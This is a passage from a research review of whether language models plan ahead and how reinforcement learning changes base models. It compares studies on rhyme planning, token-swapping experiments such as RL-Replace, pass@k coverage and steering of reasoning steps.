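| Study | Evidence it looks for in couplets | Verdict |
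|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for a rhyme change the last word and make the lead-up suit it | Forward planning in larger Qwen3 models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the lead-up favours that sound | Planning in all 23 models, weaker in small ones |
| Ma and Rui | Swapping activations at the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
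| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing features for one word changes the line and removes the word | None in the tuned Gemma-2-2B |

Some of the disagreement is about how specific a plan must be. A model that plans for any word rhyming with "night" can pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Nainani and colleagues', which requires a plan for one particular token.

Where the activations are changed also matters. Changing them at the word "fright" is much like editing the prompt, since the model can attend to that word whenever it generates a rhyme. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning. Ma and Rui looked for stronger evidence, a model that moves information about the rhyme to a new position before it starts the line.

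The two tests of backward planning also differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, so the steering may have been able to force the rhyme onto almost any lead-up, hiding a modest amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the lead-up could suggest the rhyme. Their test is more sensitive, but a model only has to beat chance to pass, and a few stock phrases like "day and night" could be enough.

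### Predictable text from tuned models

An earlier comparison shows that repetition can look like planning. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected 100 completions for each of 80 prompts from base and tuned models. On average, 60% of a tuned model's completions for a prompt shared the same string of ten tokens (words or word pieces). The tuned model's completions also often followed the same outline, which the paper calls an implicit blueprint, while the base model's completions had no common outline. Probes predicted the next few tokens better for the tuned version of Llama 2 7B than for the base version.

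Text that follows nearly the same outline every time is easy to predict, like the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. The base model's activations were also better at predicting the tuned model's text than the tuned model's activations were at predicting the base model's text. We can't tell from these measurements whether the tuned model plans more or just writes more predictable text.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why reinforcement learning might strengthen planning. In pre-training, a model that would have chosen the wrong article is still given the right one from the training text before it predicts the noun. A model trained on its own output has to continue from the wrong article, so it benefits more from planning.

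### How far ahead

All of these plans are short. Choosing "an" to fit "accountant" requires planning only one word past the next, and the rhymes in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. In general text, their probes were no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than guesses based on word frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that predictions draw most on recent computations.

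The longest-range evidence comes from fiction. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four tuned models write 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each one as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Probes of the activations at the end of an event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on each type's overall frequency. But beyond the next event, the probes didn't reliably beat predictors given only the story's text so far. The activations may therefore contain little about later events that a reader couldn't guess.

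Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo-3.1-32B at every token towards changes between characters. At high strengths, this altered how often such changes occurred. The same method failed in Gemma. Steering at every token shows that researchers can influence a story's content, but not that the model planned it.

Event types are also much vaguer than a plan. Ilse's plan has several steps, and she may not row across until two pages later. To show latent planning of that kind, researchers would need to find a representation of the crossing soon after the bridge falls, then show that suppressing it removes both the crossing and the earlier request for the boat. None of these studies ran such a test, and evidence that a model plans a word or a rhyme a few tokens ahead doesn't show that it has a plan of action spanning paragraphs. Most of the models in Ma and Rui's study found their rhymes by using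 a word already in the text. A base model could follow Ilse's plan in the same way if the plan is in the text.

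## Borrowing decisions from a trained model

A tuned model can write a plan into the text for the base model to follow, or supply a few of the words as the base model writes. Either method can give much better results than the base model alone, but makes it harder to tell which model did the planning.

### Exploring with one model, developing with another

*The Compleat Cybornaut* recommends a practice it calls "Base to explore / RLHF to exploit" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The user has a base model generate many branches, such as storylines, research directions or questions about a topic. The user then picks the most promising branches and continues them with a tuned model, which tends to reason better, recall facts more reliably and write less nonsense.

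For Orrin, the base model might write twenty openings, one of which has Ilse thinking of a rope across the gap. The user picks that one, and the tuned model works out who will hold each end and when. The base model supplied only the idea, so the finished plan isn't evidence that it could have written the plan alone. Response 4 in the 2023 transcripts has the same problem.

One way to measure the base model's contribution is to give the tuned model the original prompt without the chosen branch. If it writes an equally good plan, the plan's quality didn't depend on the base model's exploration. A tuned model that takes over a rambling story may also keep rambling. The hand-off can even make the results worse, as it did when Wang and colleagues had the RL-trained Olmo-3-7B continue its base model's openings.

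### Swapping one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues took single tokens from a trained model instead of whole passages. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics and tested it before and after training on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Each model wrote 16 answers per problem, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The base model got 10.0% right and the trained model got 19.3%.

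They then combined the two models with a rule called RL-Replace, which a program applies at every position:

1. Both models read the text so far and rank the possible next tokens.
2. If they rank the same token first, the program samples the next token from the base model as usual, at a temperature of 0.6.
3. If they rank different tokens first, the program writes the trained model's top token.
4. Both models read the longer text, and the process repeats.

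The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the score rose to 18.4%. Zhang and colleagues express such results as a share of the gain from training:

recovery = (score with the change − base score) / (RL-trained score − base score)

RL-Replace recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500 it recovered 107% for the same pair of models, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

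Only 4% of the tokens are borrowed, but each one also changes what the base model writes next. Answers written with RL-Replace averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

An answer contained about 250 borrowed tokens. None of them was the base model's first choice, so each had a probability of at most one half under the base model. Specifying them all therefore takes at least 250 bits, compared with at most 23 for the choices in the Loom example. Many borrowed tokens surely make no difference to the answer, such as "Maybe" in place of "Perhaps". But the answer still isn't the base model's unaided work, just as an essay wouldn't be unaided if a better writer had changed 250 of its words.

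### "Alright" and "Wait"

All 1,920 answers written with RL-Replace began with "Alright". The base model's first choice was usually "To" (51.5%) or "Assistant" (42.8%). The choice of "Assistant" suggests that the base model was often continuing the chat transcript in the prompt instead of starting on the problem, so part of the gain may come from fixing the format.

Zhang and colleagues forced the first word on the base model and let it write the rest, to see how much that word contributed. They also tried other ways of imitating the trained model.

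| Method | One attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

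"Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added 5.2 percentage points, or another 56% of the gain. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's choices rather than from avoiding unlucky samples.

The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but two rules for inserting the word into the base model's answers gave poor results. One rule inserted it whenever the base model started a new heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. The other inserted it whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens. Accuracy with that rule was 6.25%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

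A well-placed "Wait" can still decide the result. One problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two families of solutions, with 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other. The base model failed all 16 times, twice answering 118, the sum of the two counts. In one RL-Replace answer, the text had just reached 118 when the base model's top choice was a new heading and the trained model's was "Wait". The next lines, mostly the base model's own, contain a check for overlap, which shows that (0, 0) belongs to both families and leads to the correct answer, 117.

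In another problem, a borrowed "Wait" didn't lead to a correction. The answer had placed the diagonals of a rhombus along the axes, and the text after "Wait" raised the question of whether they had to lie there. They didn't, but the answer kept the assumption and was wrong, a failure to follow through much like those in the 2023 stories.

Only 2.6% of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were openings, pauses or similar reflective words, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. The places where training matters are fairly easy to find, because they are mostly places where the base model is unsure, but choosing the right token there is hard. A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities and the position in the text ranked a place of large disagreement above an ordinary one 97% to 98% of the time.

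Power sampling didn't find those tokens. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025, while always taking the most likely token scored 16.7% and 13.3%. It also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, as expected from a method that favours likely text. On MATH-500, it scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary sampling but solved fewer problems at least once in eight tries, 400 compared with 408.

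### Why "Alright" did less here

Wang and colleagues got much larger gains from an opening cue. Their results are easier to compare with Zhang and colleagues' when both use the same measure:

| Base model | Test | Gain from the cue | Share of the gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 35.7 points | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 11.3 points | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 14.4 points | 99% |
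| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 19.9 points | 121% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.2 points | 35% |

Difficulty seems to explain part of the difference. Olmo's cue recovered all of the gain on MATH-500 but only half on AIME, where a long solution has more places to go wrong after a good start. But difficulty can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-14B's cue did better than reinforcement learning on AIME.

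That last result depends partly on which trained model is used for comparison. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on problems from the MATH collection, which are generally easier than AIME, while Zhang and colleagues used a large set of competition problems. A weaker trained model makes the cue's share look bigger, but this difference doesn't explain why Qwen3-14B gained six times as many points as Qwen3-4B. Perhaps the larger model is better at finishing the kind of solution that "Alright" begins.

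Wang and colleagues also set a higher token limit, 31,744 compared with Zhang and colleagues' 8,192. Olmo's "Okay" completions averaged 6,700 tokens even on MATH-500, so the lower limit might cut off many attempts at harder problems. It also held back Zhang and colleagues' trained model, so it could have raised or lowered the cue's share.

Wang and colleagues searched for a cue for each model and prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead took "Alright" from their trained model's answers, so a better opening may exist for their prompt. Their base model's score also varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, which makes the 3.2-point gain uncertain.

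Running both Qwen models on the same 120 problems, with the same prompt, the longer limit and a cue found by search for each model, would tell most of these explanations apart.

### Coverage at 256 attempts

Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B's answers more alike. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2, and RL-Replace 9.7. In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this variety helps when a model gets many attempts.

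| Model and attempts | Base | RL-trained | RL-Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1 attempt | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, 256 attempts | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1 attempt | 19.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 256 attempts | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

For the 4B model at 256 attempts, RL-Replace's lead over the trained model has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model has an interval of −0.3 to 10.7, so it could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking 92% of whole answers from the trained model and 8% from the base model. That matched RL-Replace at one attempt but solved only 61.5% at 256, where mixing tokens within each answer worked better.

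This comparison uses equal numbers of attempts but unequal amounts of computation. RL-Replace runs both models for every token and writes longer answers than the base model, so each attempt processes nearly four times as many tokens. The 256 attempts per problem took about 1,012 hours of GPU time. The base model's coverage rose by nine points when its attempts doubled from 128 to 256, so it might well catch up if given equal computation. Anyone who already has the trained model can get the same single-attempt accuracy by running it alone, with about half the computation. Zhang and colleagues offer RL-Replace as a way to find where the gain comes from, not as a practical method.

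### More solutions, or the same ones more often?

Trained models often lose their lead over the models they started from when both get many attempts at a problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this in several model families on mathematics, code and questions about images. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models were ahead at pass@1, but the models they started from usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts.

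In one training run by Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on held-out competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but adds no new ones and even loses some.

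The conclusion relies on high pass@k scores, which can overstate the ability of a model that guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a 23% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model that tries many plausible numbers could do better, while a trained model that keeps giving the same answer is unlikely to reach the right one by luck.

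To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Of the remaining hard problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Coding problems, which are harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern, although those comparisons started from tuned models. Guessing therefore doesn't explain all the correct answers, but the AIME check covers very few problems.

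They also measured perplexity, which tells how surprising a text y of T tokens is to a model, given the problem x:

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})]

A perplexity of 2 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of coin tosses. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as its own more likely answers. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model could already have written the trained model's answers.

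But an average over thousands of tokens can hide the few that matter. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at every token, giving a perplexity of 1.11. If ten of those probabilities drop to 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, but the answer becomes more than 10¹⁹ times less likely. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the gain, so low perplexity is weak evidence that a base model would ever write the whole answer.

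### Choosing the next kind of step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the ability to take a reasoning step from the decision to take it. Their method has three parts:

1. Sort the sentences in a trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, using the model's activations. Checking a result and setting a subgoal are examples of the behaviours they hoped to separate.
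2. For each kind, train a steering vector that pushes the base model towards writing such a step.
3. Let the base model write. Wherever the two models would choose different tokens, use the trained model's activations to identify the kind of step it would take, and add the matching vector to the base model.

The trained model chooses the kind of step, and the base model writes it. Across four RL-trained models and three mathematics tests, this recovered an average of 76% of the gain from training while steering about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For two of the models, choosing the kind of step at random instead cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

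Recovery on MATH-500 was higher for the smaller models: 95% at 0.5 billion parameters and 83% at 1.5 billion, compared with 50% at 7 billion and 60% at 32 billion. Much of the larger models' gain is still unexplained. The vectors were also fitted using the trained model's own next tokens, so they may carry more than information about timing.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. The base model's uncertainty shows where a decision is needed, and the trained model supplies the decision. In the problem about pairs of whole numbers, the base model could carry out the overlap check once the text prompted it to.

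### Abilities that training adds

Some base models have less to draw on. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small base models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor, but after training Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

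Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on a small set of solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed these behaviours. After that, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama level with Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, but filler text of the same length didn't help. Llama had mainly lacked these habits, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviours that already appear in successful attempts.

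The strongest evidence here that training can add abilities also comes from distillation, which is training a model on another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled version solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested. Venhoff and colleagues' steering recovered only 11% of the gain in distilled models. This may be because those models had learned steps that their base models couldn't take, but the method may also have failed to find the right vectors. In either case the new abilities came from a teacher, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning can discover them.

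*Curriculum* training might get around that limit. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and the training program samples eight answers, the chance of any reward is about 0.08%. Starting with easier problems could raise the success rate until the harder ones begin to earn rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would have the same effect. Their runs lasted a few hundred steps, far less training than today's leading models receive.

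The reward may matter as much as the amount of training when a model is learning to plan. Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama to check its work, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. The last two behaviours are the closest to planning. When Llama was taught all four together, reinforcement learning on Countdown reduced those two and increased the others. Countdown uses few numbers, so a model may earn the reward by trying combinations and checking them, without a plan. Ilse can't try several ways of getting insulin across a river and keep the one that works, so training on puzzles like Countdown could strengthen the wrong habits for her problem.
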